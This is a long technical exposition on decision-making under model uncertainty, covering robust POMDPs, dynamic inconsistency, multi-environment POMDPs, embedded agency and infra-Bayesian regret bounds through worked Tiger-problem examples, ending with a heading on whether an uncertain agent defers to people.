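| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74, 0.67, 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did about as well as expected with two or four goals, but often much worse with one goal. The threshold cannot explain this, because all three thresholds select the same tiles. Even at its best, the method works only if good options outnumber corrupt ones, and in some runs, which the average doesn't show, the agent chose the corrupt tile and stayed there.

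### Giving the agent a belief about its sensor

Engineers usually deal with unreliable sensors by adding the sensor's condition to the hidden state. In the Tiger problem, the state then includes the tiger's position and whether the agent's hearing works, and each combination has its own observation probabilities. The transition probabilities specify how often a working sensor breaks and whether it can recover. The agent updates its belief and plans as before.

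Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that its hearing repeats the first sound of each round. The table shows its belief after a run of sounds from the same side.

| Sounds, all from one side | Belief without a fault state | Belief with a fault state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.972 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| 10 | Nearly 1 | 0.946 |
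| 17 | Nearly 1 | 0.904 |

After the fourth sound, each new sound that agrees with the earlier ones makes the agent less sure where the tiger is, because independent sounds would probably have disagreed by then. After the seventeenth, the agent would rather walk away than open a door.

The fault state does not prevent the early losses, because the agent is still confident enough to open a door after three agreeing sounds. If the echo is present in every round and the agent learns only from the sounds, it needs five rounds of unanimous sounds before three more no longer justify opening a door. It learns about the fault faster by seeing what is behind the door. Finding the tiger once after three agreeing sounds multiplies the odds of a fault by 44.

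The agent can recognise only the faults that the designer has listed. If its hearing drifts slowly, an agent whose model includes only "working" and "repeating" will favour whichever fits better, though both are wrong. Longer lists require more computation. Ten sensors that can each be working or broken multiply the number of states by 1,024, and faults that affect several sensors together need their own probabilities. A fixed list cannot represent an adversary who adapts to the agent's plan.

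Some faults stay hidden even when the agent's model includes them. Suppose someone may have swapped the wires of the agent's two microphones, so that 85% of its sounds come from the wrong side. Every sequence of sounds is as probable with swapped wires as without, since the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. If the agent gives this fault a probability of 0.1, no amount of listening can make it more than 90% sure where the tiger is. It needs to be 91% sure to open a door, so it walks away from every round, even if the wires are fine. A few sounds heard with the tiger in view would show whether the wires are swapped.

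## Can one plan be made good for every model in a set?

An engineer may know that the Tiger agent's hearing is between 75% and 85% accurate without having any reason to call one value in that range more probable than another. The agent can still plan. It collects the models that the engineer regards as possible in an *uncertainty set*, with no probabilities attached, and judges each plan by its value in the model where that plan does worst. A *robust POMDP* is a POMDP with such a set in place of exact probabilities. Its solution is the plan π that maximises

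min V(π; M), taken over all models M in the set.

If the true model is in the set, the plan's true value cannot be lower than its minimum value across the set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) states this guarantee for agents that can see the state, and the same reasoning holds for agents that can't. An ordinary planner has no such lower bound. The agent that assumed 85% accuracy expected 5.16 per round but earned 0.50 when its accuracy was 75%.

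In the Tiger round, lower accuracy makes every "wait for a lead" plan worse. The robust plan is therefore the best plan for the lowest accuracy in the set.

| Accuracies in the set | Robust plan | Guaranteed value | Value if the accuracy is really 85% | Regret at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% only | Lead of three | 5.16 | 5.16 | 0 |
| 80% to 85% | Lead of three | 3.46 | 5.16 | 0 |
| 75% to 85% | Lead of four | 0.85 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
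| 65% to 85% | Walk away | 0 | 0 | 5.16 |

Once the set includes values below about 73.6%, any plan in which the agent listens loses on average in the worst case, so the agent leaves at once. The guarantee sets a minimum on what the agent earns but doesn't limit its regret.

### Rectangular sets

A realistic model contains thousands of uncertain probabilities, and a planner cannot try every combination. Most algorithms therefore assume *rectangularity*: the unknown probabilities for one state and action can take any permitted value, whatever the values for other states and actions. The planner can then find the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. For an agent that sees the state, this gives a robust Bellman equation,

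V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ min Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) },

where the minimum is over the permitted next-state distributions for s and a.

The assumption can add models that nobody believes. Suppose one expert thinks the agent's hearing is 95% accurate when the tiger is on the left and 75% accurate when it is on the right, and another expert thinks the reverse. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so the lead-of-three plan is worth 3.58 according to both experts. A rectangular set that contains both opinions must also contain a model with 75% accuracy on both sides. In that model the same plan is worth only 0.50, so a rectangular planner waits for a lead of four instead, which has a guaranteed value of 0.85. According to either expert, this plan is worth 3.20, less than the 3.58 of the plan it replaced.

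### A game against nature

Researchers describe the worst case using an imaginary opponent, *nature*, who picks the probabilities to lower the agent's reward. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) show that the answer depends on the rules nature must follow, such as whether it must choose one model and keep it or may choose again at every step. In their delivery drone example, a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind changes the probabilities during the flight. They also allow cases in between, such as a city that might try out several positions for its no-fly-zone monitors before making one permanent.

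In the Tiger round with accuracies from 75% to 85%, the two rules give the same result. Every correct sound helps the agent, so the worst case under either rule is an accuracy of 75% throughout. The choice of rule matters when the agent can learn. Suppose again that someone may have swapped the agent's microphone wires, but the agent can first test its hearing with the tiger in view. If the wiring is fixed, the agent can earn close to 5.16 in the round. If nature may swap the wires before every listen, the test gives no information about later sounds, and the agent should walk away.

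Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that fixed and changing nature give the same values in rectangular problems with a finite horizon or discounting, provided the agent sees the state. Such an agent can act well without memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice when the agent returns to a state. An agent in a POMDP relies on memory, and nature can exploit this by responding to earlier events. In a small rectangular example, Bovy and colleagues find that the best plan guarantees 66⅔ against a fixed nature but only 65½ against a changing one.

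The information nature has when it chooses can matter far more. In another of their examples, one unknown probability p between 0.1 and 0.9 affects the agent's two actions in opposite ways. If nature sees the action before setting p, the agent can guarantee only 30, but if nature has to set p first, the agent can guarantee 150 by tossing a fair coin to choose between the actions.

Published methods differ in how they assume nature chooses the model. Of the six that Bovy and colleagues classify, four assume that nature can change the model at every step after seeing the agent's action, and two assume that nature fixes it in advance. Takayuki Osogami's *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2015), which extended planning over beliefs to uncertain probabilities, is one of the four. Soroush Saghafian's 2018 paper defines its problem with one fixed, unknown model but solves it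 with a method for a changing one. Using such a method on a fixed-model problem, such as the dented blade, gives a valid lower bound that may be needlessly low.

### Why a single belief is not enough

Belief updates use the model's probabilities, so they can differ across the set. If the Tiger agent's listening accuracy is between 65% and 85%, then after three sounds from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left could be anywhere from 0.865 to 0.995. When nature can change the model, the update rule also needs nature's latest choice, which the agent never observes.

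Keeping the whole range of beliefs still omits how well each model predicted the history. Suppose a fixed model assigned a probability of one in a million to the agent's observations so far. The agent's later actions can then change its plan's overall value in that model by at most a millionth of the range of the remaining rewards. To continue with the plan that was best at the start, the agent therefore needs both the belief that each model implies and the probability that each model assigned to the history.

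An agent that drops the second of these and re-evaluates the worst case after each observation can end up working against its own plan. Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and the agent's wires may be swapped. Before the agent hears anything, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5 in both models. After a sound from the left, it is 0.85 if the wires are correct and 0.15 if they are swapped. A sound from the right reverses these two numbers. Whatever the agent hears, the probability widens from 0.5 to a range from 0.15 to 0.85. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*.

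Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 10 if the tiger is on the left and loses 6 if it is on the right. Without listening, the agent values the bet at 2. If it will hear one free sound first, its best advance plan is to take the bet whatever it hears, which is also worth 2 in both models. But once a sound arrives, the bet's worst-case value is 10 × 0.15 − 6 × 0.85 = −3.6, so the agent declines. This reversal, in which the agent follows the same worst-case rule before and after the observation but reaches opposite decisions, is called *dynamic inconsistency*. If the agent can foresee that it will decline, it should be willing to pay up to 2 to avoid hearing the sound.

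Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004), illustrate the same problem with a doctor who has to tell flu from tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. The doctor knows how common each disease is but not how either is related to neighbourhood. If one patient in three has tuberculosis, a doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong a third of the time. A doctor who conditions on the address knows only that the probability of tuberculosis is somewhere from 0 to 1, has to toss a coin to protect against the worst case, and is wrong half the time.

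Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation is the best worst-case rule when the agent knows nothing about how the observation relates to the outcome and the agent's losses depend only on its action and the outcome. The doctor who ignores the address also has no prediction error, since she expects to be wrong a third of the time and is. But she can have high regret, because if the address revealed the disease perfectly, she could have used it to get the other third of her diagnoses right.

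This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes a single probability distribution. If the agent gave swapped wires any definite probability, it would never expect to lose by hearing a free sound. The conflict arises because the worst case before the sound can differ from the worst case after it. Grünwald and Halpern's follow-up paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, distinguishes an opponent who must choose the distribution before the observation from one who can choose it afterwards. Someone who wired the microphones yesterday is an opponent of the first kind, so the agent should keep to its advance plan and take the bet.

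The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that the inconsistency disappears if the set is rectangular over time, meaning that it allows any model after one observation to be combined with any other model after a different observation. In the example, the set must then include a model where the tiger is on the left with probability 0.15 whichever sound the agent hears, which contradicts the even odds the agent was sure of. The agent now declines the bet from the start and never changes its mind, but it gives up a bet worth 2 with either wiring.

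### From a set of models to a set of starting beliefs

When the uncertainty set is a short list of models, a planner can avoid both the artificial combinations and a nature that changes its choice over time. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies such lists, which arise, for example, when several experts disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. Every model has the same states, actions and observations, but the probabilities and rewards may differ. Nature picks one model at the start and cannot switch.

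Their main step is to make the model's index part of the hidden state, as a Bayes-adaptive agent would. Nature's choice of a model then becomes a choice of starting belief. The value function of an ordinary POMDP already gives a value for every starting belief, so the robust value is the minimum of that function over the beliefs nature may choose.

In the mining robot example, the two types of ore are the two models, and x is the probability of type 1. Using the type-1 mode at once is worth 50x, using the type-2 mode at once is worth 50(1 − x), and repeating the safe mode is worth 37.5 on either ore. At even odds, no plan is worth more than repeating the safe mode, so the lowest point of the value function is 37.5 and the robust robot uses the safe mode.

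If the robot had only the two special modes and could not check the ore, the lowest point would be 25, at x = ½. Neither mode guarantees 25, because each is worth 0 on the wrong ore, but a fair coin toss between them does. Randomising can therefore help a robust planner. A pair of linear programs finds the belief that is worst for the agent and the probabilities with which the agent should mix its plans. The mixture contains only plans that are optimal for that belief, so the robust agent behaves like a Bayesian agent that has the least favourable prior and uses those probabilities to break ties.

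For larger problems, *Multi-Environment POMDPs* adapts HSVI, a planner that tightens lower and upper bounds on the optimal value. After each trial, the adapted version finds the starting belief where the lower bound is lowest and begins the next trial there. It stops when the gap between the bounds at the worst belief is small enough.

In tests on RockSample, the robust plan's guaranteed value was close to the values of separate plans in the models they were made for, and far above the worst value from planning for the wrong model. Computation time was the main obstacle. On a three-by-three grid with one good rock and two models, the robust plan took about twice as long to compute as all the separate plans combined. It took 18 times as long with three models and 65 times as long with four. A bird problem with three states, three actions and three experts took 34 minutes to solve when the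 experts disagreed about both transitions and observations. A version with four states was still far from solved after an hour.

The experts must also measure rewards on the same scale. If one expert scores every outcome ten points lower than the others do, that expert's model may become the worst case merely because of the scoring.

### Searching for robust controllers

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for sets that contain a whole range of probabilities. The method starts with some model in the set and computes a good finite-state controller for it. It then finds the model in which this controller does worst, plans again for that model, and repeats. In the Tiger round with accuracies from 75% to 85%, planning for 85% produces a plan that waits for a lead of three. That plan does worst at 75%, where the best plan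 waits for a lead of four. The new plan also does worst at 75%, so the search stops.

This alternation does not always converge. In the ore example, the best reply to type 1 is the type-1 mode, whose worst case is type 2, and the best reply to type 2 is the type-2 mode, whose worst case is type 1. A planner that only exchanged best replies would alternate between these two modes forever and never find the safe mode. Galesloot and colleagues state that convergence requires each new controller to improve on the last, and that they have not proved their own algorithm does this.

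The algorithm trains a recurrent neural network, which can learn what to remember, to imitate a fast approximate planner on each pessimistic model. It then groups the network's internal states into a small number of memory nodes, which form a controller. The controller's worst-case value can be calculated exactly under the rules of the game, whereas the network's value can only be estimated by simulation. Because the calculation lets nature choose different probabilities for each memory node, it gives a lower bound, possibly a pessimistic one, on performance against an opponent that cannot see the agent's memory. The algorithm keeps the best controller found in any round.

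Galesloot and colleagues tested their method on a task in which an aircraft has to avoid an intruder. The probabilities for how the pilot responds and how the intruder turns each lie between 0.6 and 0.8. Their method's median worst-case cost over 20 runs was 103.3, against 116.0 for the best result of the leading earlier method. Even an agent that sees the state can't get below 94.2, so the median controller was within 10% of the best possible. The earlier method did better on a task that depends on gathering information, provided it was limited to three memory nodes. Galesloot and colleagues suggest this is because their network imitates planners that are poor at gathering information.

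The experiments also included controllers trained on a single fixed model or on random models from the set. In one environment these did as well as the robust controllers, and in another a controller trained on a fixed model at the upper end of the range did slightly better. Other choices of training model gave much worse controllers, and the designer would not know in advance which choice would work well.

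Shazman and colleagues instead plan online for agents that see the state. They allow for every transition distribution within a given total variation distance of an estimated one. Their planner samples next states from the estimated model, then shifts probability towards the worst outcomes. In two test domains with wrong dynamics, it had far fewer catastrophic failures than the ordinary planner on which it is based. Its formal guarantee, like those for particle planners, is impractical to achieve. With a discount of 0.95, two actions and a permitted distance of 0.1, the guarantee requires more than 500 million samples for each action at every node of a tree 22 levels deep to come within 1 of a maximum value of 20.

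### Robust planning is as hard as a game

Bovy and colleagues (2024) recast robust POMDPs as *partially observable stochastic games*, in which two players, here the agent and nature, act with limited information and outcomes depend partly on chance. They used this to prove that an optimal robust plan always exists for a finite horizon. They left open whether an equilibrium between the agent and nature exists for an infinite horizon with discounting.

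Two papers prove that one can also go in the opposite direction, from games to robust POMDPs. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) does this for logical goals, such as never entering an unsafe state. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) does it for rewards. Both assume rectangular sets with a finite number of corners and a nature that can choose again at every step. After the agent acts, nature picks a corner of the permitted set. For hearing between 75% and 85% accurate, the corners are 75% and 85%, and nature can produce any accuracy in between by choosing between them at random.

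The translation for rewards keeps the whole probability distribution of the total reward, up to a change of scale. So it works for planners whose objective depends on the worst fraction of runs or on the variance, as well as for those that maximise the average.

Robust POMDPs are as hard to solve as these games because the translations work in both directions. Deciding whether some plan avoids an unsafe state on every possible run takes linear time if the agent sees the state, but is EXPTIME-complete if it doesn't, which means it provably needs exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm can decide in general whether some plan stays safe forever with at least a given probability. For discounted rewards, as in an ordinary POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the value but cannot always decide whether it exceeds a given threshold. Most of these difficulties arise even when the agent has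 a single, correct model.

### How wide should the set be?

The usual objection to robust planning is that it is too cautious. A single pessimistic model can determine the plan even if nobody takes that model seriously. For example, the possibility of 65% accuracy makes the Tiger agent give up a game worth 5.16 per round.

The usual reply is that the designer chooses the set and can shrink it with data. Shazman and colleagues propose basing its size on statistical confidence intervals or domain knowledge. The table shows what the Tiger agent does if an engineer tests its hearing, finds that 85% of the readings are correct, and uses an approximate 95% confidence interval as the uncertainty set.

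| Test readings | Accuracies in the set | Robust plan | Guaranteed value | Regret if the accuracy is really 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% to 100% | Walk away | 0 | 5.16 |
| 40 | 74% to 96% | Lead of four | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 78% to 92% | Lead of three | 2.46 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 83% to 87% | Lead of three | 4.53 | 0 |

A hundred readings are enough to remove the excess caution here. The guarantee now depends on the interval containing the true accuracy, which it fails to do in about one test series in twenty.

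This reply works less well when the agent has to gather the data itself. In the earlier example, the machine is either sound or fragile. Running it at reduced speed is worth 16 in both cases, and trying full speed until the first failure is worth 20 if the machine is sound and 15.43 if it is fragile. A robust agent chooses reduced speed and learns nothing about which machine it has, so its set of models never shrinks. It gives up a gain of 4 if the machine is sound to avoid a loss of 0.57 if it is fragile.

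A different criterion mentioned by Grünwald and Halpern, *minimax regret*, removes the problem in this case. It chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 4 for reduced speed and 0.57 for the experiment, so an agent using this criterion tries full speed. The agent then no longer has the highest possible guaranteed value.

The opposite danger is that the set leaves out the true model. If the true model is close to one in the set, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose some model in the set gives every plan a value within δ of its true value. Then the robust plan's true value is at least its guaranteed value minus δ, and the step-by-step bounds for nearly correct models can supply δ. For example, if the agent prepares for accuracies from 75% to 85% but its hearing is 70% accurate, it loses 2.94 per round instead of earning the guaranteed 0.85. Waiting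 for a lead of three would lose more, 4.43 per round.

The robust plan may do worse than the ordinary one when the model is wrong in a way that the set does not include. In the room with the echo, where every sound in a round repeats the first, an engineer who tests only first sounds will see the interval narrow toward 85% as he takes more readings. The lead-of-three plan loses 9.5 per round there. The more cautious lead-of-four plan loses 10.5, because it takes the penalty for one more useless sound before opening the same door.

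If the engineer added a model with the echo to the list, the robust agent would walk away from every round, even in rooms without an echo, because no plan earns more than 0 in the room with the echo.

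## What can be promised when no hypothesis describes the whole world?

The engineer could add the echo to the agent's list of models because he had thought of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent in the physical world can never hold a list long enough to guarantee that the true model is on it.

They compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game it might be. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her mind is a small part of it. The POMDP agent is like Alexei, while a real robot is like Emmy. The argument runs as follows:

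1. The agent is part of the world it acts on, and smaller than that world.
2. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent in every detail, and therefore the model itself.
3. So the agent cannot hold a complete true model, and realizability fails.
4. Guarantees that assume realizability therefore do not apply to it.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of any physical machine, though it often makes no practical difference. A chess computer is part of the world, but its circuits don't change the rules of chess. The premise matters when the agent's rewards depend on things too complicated for it to model, or on people who anticipate what it will do.

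The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a program can contain its own source code and a short program can produce an enormous output. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer that also runs the agent, and measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, so a vast world can be simple. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Bayes' rule needs those consequences, which include the probability of an observation under a hypothesis. The agent's limited computation is therefore enough to support the argument.

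Self-reference creates a further difficulty, because an agent that could compute what its model predicts it will do could do the opposite and make the model false. AIXI has a related problem. It considers only computable worlds, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is not itself computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant describe a solution called reflective oracles, which avoid contradictions by giving random answers in the cases that would cause them. Agents with such an oracle can include each other in their hypotheses, but they need unlimited computing power.

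Even if every hypothesis is false, the ln(1/w) bound on prediction error still holds in a weaker form. The agent's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with prior weight w by at most ln(1/w). No comparable result covers rewards. Demski and Garrabrant note that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability.

### Is a good approximation enough?

A model may not need to be complete if it is close enough. The step-by-step regret bounds support this for models whose error is small enough at every step. That may be enough for a robot in a well-measured warehouse.

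However, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such results typically require the approximation to be good everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. Demski and Garrabrant note that embedded agents also face a different kind of problem, such as reasoning about consequences they have not yet computed. The reply therefore works where someone can establish how large the error is.

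Good performance under every hypothesis on the list also doesn't ensure good performance outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example. Suppose one button always earns 1 and another earns 0, and after each press a light is either on or off. Under each of the agent's hypotheses, the light comes on with a fixed probability for each button. The agent presses the worthless button for as long as the light alternates between off and on, and switches permanently to the other button once the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis the pattern soon breaks, so the agent wastes at most about 2.2 presses on average, but if the light always alternates, the agent presses the worthless button forever.

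That policy is contrived, but an exactly Bayes-optimal agent can fail as well. Suppose the lights spell out a Morse code message that promises a large reward if the agent keeps pressing the worthless button until a certain turn. If its prior favours hypotheses in which such promises come true, the agent complies. When no reward arrives, the lights spell out a new promise. With a suitable prior, the agent can waste a substantial share of its life this way, even though it could have learned to act well in any world on its list.

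### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, introduced in 2020 by Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, works without complete hypotheses. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that an agent that cannot learn the true environment may still learn some of its properties.

A hypothesis is now a closed convex set of probability distributions, where "convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For an agent that acts, the hypothesis assigns such a set to each action. The hypothesis is true if the world's actual probabilities for each action lie within that action's set, whatever has happened so far. Within these sets, the probabilities may change over time and even respond to the agent's past behaviour. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more precise than others.

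An infra-Bayesian agent judges plans by their worst case under each hypothesis, as a robust planner does over its single uncertainty set. But the agent has many hypotheses, each of them such a set, and learns which ones hold.

The standard example is a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. An ordinary Bayesian needs a probability for every bit, including the odd ones. Suppose it has two hypotheses:

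- **A:** even bits are always 0, and odd bits are 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- **B:** even bits are 0 with probability 0.8, and odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9.

Suppose the odd bits happen to be 1 for 20 pairs in a row. Each pair has a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.72 under B, so the odds in favour of B grow by a factor of about 1,500. The agent then gives the next even bit a 20% chance of being 1, although no even bit has ever been 1 and A's predictions for the even bits were exactly right. It would refuse to pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 when the next even bit is 0, and so miss a certain gain of 0.1. Adding a third hypothesis, with even bits always 0 and odd bits usually 1, would solve the problem only until the odd bits stopped being mostly 1.

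The partial hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which every even bit is 0, and it doesn't specify probabilities for the odd bits. The ticket is worth 1 under every distribution in the set, so the agent buys it. However, the agent would refuse a ticket that costs 0.4 and pays 1 when the next odd bit is 1, because in the worst case that ticket is worth nothing. The Bayesian who believes B would buy it and gain 0.6 each time the run of ones continued. To exploit the run, the infra-Bayesian agent needs another partial hypothesis, for example that each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.9.

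A designer can also make a partial hypothesis by removing detail from a large model. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* describes how to do this by merging states. The merged state's set contains every next-state distribution of the original states and all mixtures of those distributions. If the detailed model is true, so is the coarse one, and any guarantee computed from the coarse model holds.

In one example, an unmanaged tiger population has a yearly extinction risk between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well its habitats are connected. It therefore has at least a 33% chance of surviving five years, however the connections change. A partial hypothesis like this gives only a range for the risk, but it is exactly true, so there is no approximation error to bound.

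### Keeping track of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents the dynamic inconsistency that made the Tiger agent with possibly swapped wires refuse a bet it had planned to take.

Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the rule with a coin. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

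| Plan | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best of these plans is to always say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

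The agent should also count the value of the branch that did not happen. Under its plan, the tails branch contributed 0.5 to the total in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it now says "heads", the totals are 1 and 0.25. If it says "tails", they are 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails", as planned.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the general rule. Each member of a hypothesis has a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and its value for a reward function f is

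λ E_μ[f] + b.

After an observation, the agent restricts μ to the histories that fit the observation. It then adds to b the expected reward from the histories it ruled out. Finally, it shifts and rescales all the members together so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 have worst-case values of 0 and 1, respectively. Shifting and rescaling do not change which plan is best. If every hypothesis has only one member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

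The same method determines whether the Tiger agent takes the bet, which wins 10 if the tiger is on the left and loses 6 if it is on the right. After a sound from the left, taking the bet contributes 3.8 to the expected payoff if the wires are correct and −1.8 if they are swapped. After a sound from the right, the agent would also have taken the bet, and that branch contributes −1.8 and 3.8, so the total is 2 in both cases. Declining now would leave −1.8 in the worst case, so the agent takes the bet. The method needs no rectangular set, but the agent must keep track of what it would have done and earned in situations that never arose.

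Worst-case reasoning can even represent a world that predicts the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing a thousand dollars. Diffractor and Vanessa include one environment for each possible prediction and add a fictional rule that contradicting the prediction brings an infinite reward. The worst case is then always an environment where the prediction is right, so taking only the closed box is worth a million dollars and taking both is worth a thousand.

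This construction works only for deterministic policies. In the coin example, saying "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin lands heads would raise the guarantee to 0.625. But Diffractor and Vanessa do not assume the agent has a source of randomness that the rest of the world cannot read or influence.

### What a regret bound means here

Let f^M(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a under a partial hypothesis M. Appel and Kosoy define the regret over T rounds as the largest value of

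T · maxₐ f^M(a) − E[total reward]

over all worlds in which M is true. This measures how far the agent falls short of the best *guarantee* that M offers, and not of the best plan for the true world.

Suppose machine A earns at least 0.6 a day and machine B at least 0.7, and both facts are among the agent's hypotheses. A actually earns 0.6 and B earns 0.9. An agent that used B only a third of the time would earn 0.7 a day and have no regret by this definition. Its regret would be 0.2 a day by the definition used for POMDPs.

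The bound applies to every true hypothesis in the agent's class at once, so the agent must do nearly as well as the best guarantee any of them provides. Appel and Kosoy chose this weaker benchmark because regret against the usual one, the best action in hindsight, must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust decision problems.

Their learning algorithm works like a prediction market. It gives each hypothesis an account and uses it to bet against the market's probabilities whenever they fall outside the set the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, those bets make money on average. The algorithm sets the probabilities so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No account can therefore keep gaining forever, so the probabilities have to move close to the set allowed by each true hypothesis. With a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the total squared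 error, measured in Hellinger distance, is at most about 19, however long the agent runs.

A further account bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. Without it, the market could predict a reward of 0.9 from a machine that yields 0.8, and the hypothesis "at least 0.7" would not bet against that prediction. The agent then uses the market's probabilities to choose actions that either keep its possible shortfall small or help it tell the hypotheses apart.

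### The proven cases

Appel and Kosoy characterise the classes of hypotheses for which regret can grow more slowly than T^p for some p below 1. Their upper and lower bounds do not match. In one case, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as √T. They also work out two special cases.

In *robust linear bandits*, each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space, and that point determines a set of linear constraints on the outcome probabilities. Kosoy (2024) introduced this setting in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* and proved a regret bound. Appel and Kosoy later reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension from Z² to Z while keeping its √T growth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

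The other case is a robust Markov decision process in which the agent sees the state and starts over after every episode. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, regret over T episodes grows as H√(S³AT), again leaving out logarithms. The bound assumes rewards are scaled so that the guarantee for an episode is at most 1. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative until about 500,000 episodes.

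An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grows faster, as T^(2/3), but on the same scale it becomes informative after about 50,000 episodes, and the new bound becomes tighter only after about 50 million. Tian and colleagues' algorithm is also computationally efficient, while Appel and Kosoy's is not. It is still an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order √T here.

Neither case involves hidden states. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* shows that hypotheses of this kind correspond to POMDPs with sets of transition probabilities and a set of starting beliefs, but the regret bounds it reports are for agents that see the state.

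Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept learning agent of this kind, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. It stores only the corner points of each set, which is enough because updating never creates new corners. They report that the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in an environment with unknown probabilities, and that it made the best choice in Newcomb's problem.

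### How much has to be true?

The agent still needs a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis no longer has to describe the whole world. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. A useful hypothesis must correctly rule something out. For example, "every even bit is 0" is false if a single even bit is 1, but "each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.999" can still be true, and it still makes the ticket for 0.9 worth buying. If all the useful hypotheses are false, the regret bound guarantees nothing useful.

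Appel and Kosoy also assume that the agent can calculate its reward from its action and observation, so an undetected leak would again not count as regret.

The charge of pessimism applies less to an infra-Bayesian agent than to a robust planner with a fixed set, because the agent can learn that an optimistic hypothesis holds and then benefit from it. It remains pessimistic about whatever its true hypotheses leave open, so it may ignore an obvious pattern in the odd-numbered bits if none of its hypotheses describes that pattern.

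### Traps

Some mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to 0 forever, and the agent does not know which is which. As in the robot's choice between the shower and the kitchen, any policy has a regret of at least ½ per step in one of the two possible worlds. Pressing a button reveals which is which, but by then the agent cannot switch. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls such traps a big open problem for both classical and infra-Bayesian learning theory. The usual solution is to assume there are no traps, as the regret bounds for learning POMDPs do.

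Appel and Kosoy's framework does not address traps either, because a true hypothesis has to hold in every round, after every possible history. For the earlier machine, which earns 0.99 per step at reduced speed but may break for good at full speed, the hypothesis "reduced speed earns 0.99" is false, because a broken machine earns nothing at any speed. If each step counts as a round, only hypotheses that guarantee nothing are true, so an agent that breaks the machine on the first day has no regret. If a whole episode counts as a round, a hypothesis can describe the breakdown, but the agent then needs a new machine for every episode.

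## Does uncertainty make an agent cautious enough to be safe?

If one of two buttons is a trap, an agent cannot safely find out which by pressing one, but someone nearby may know. Many researchers hope that an agent unsure of what people want will ask before it acts and let them stop it. The agent needs no special rule to defer to people if deferring has the highest expected utility.

### Learning what a person wants

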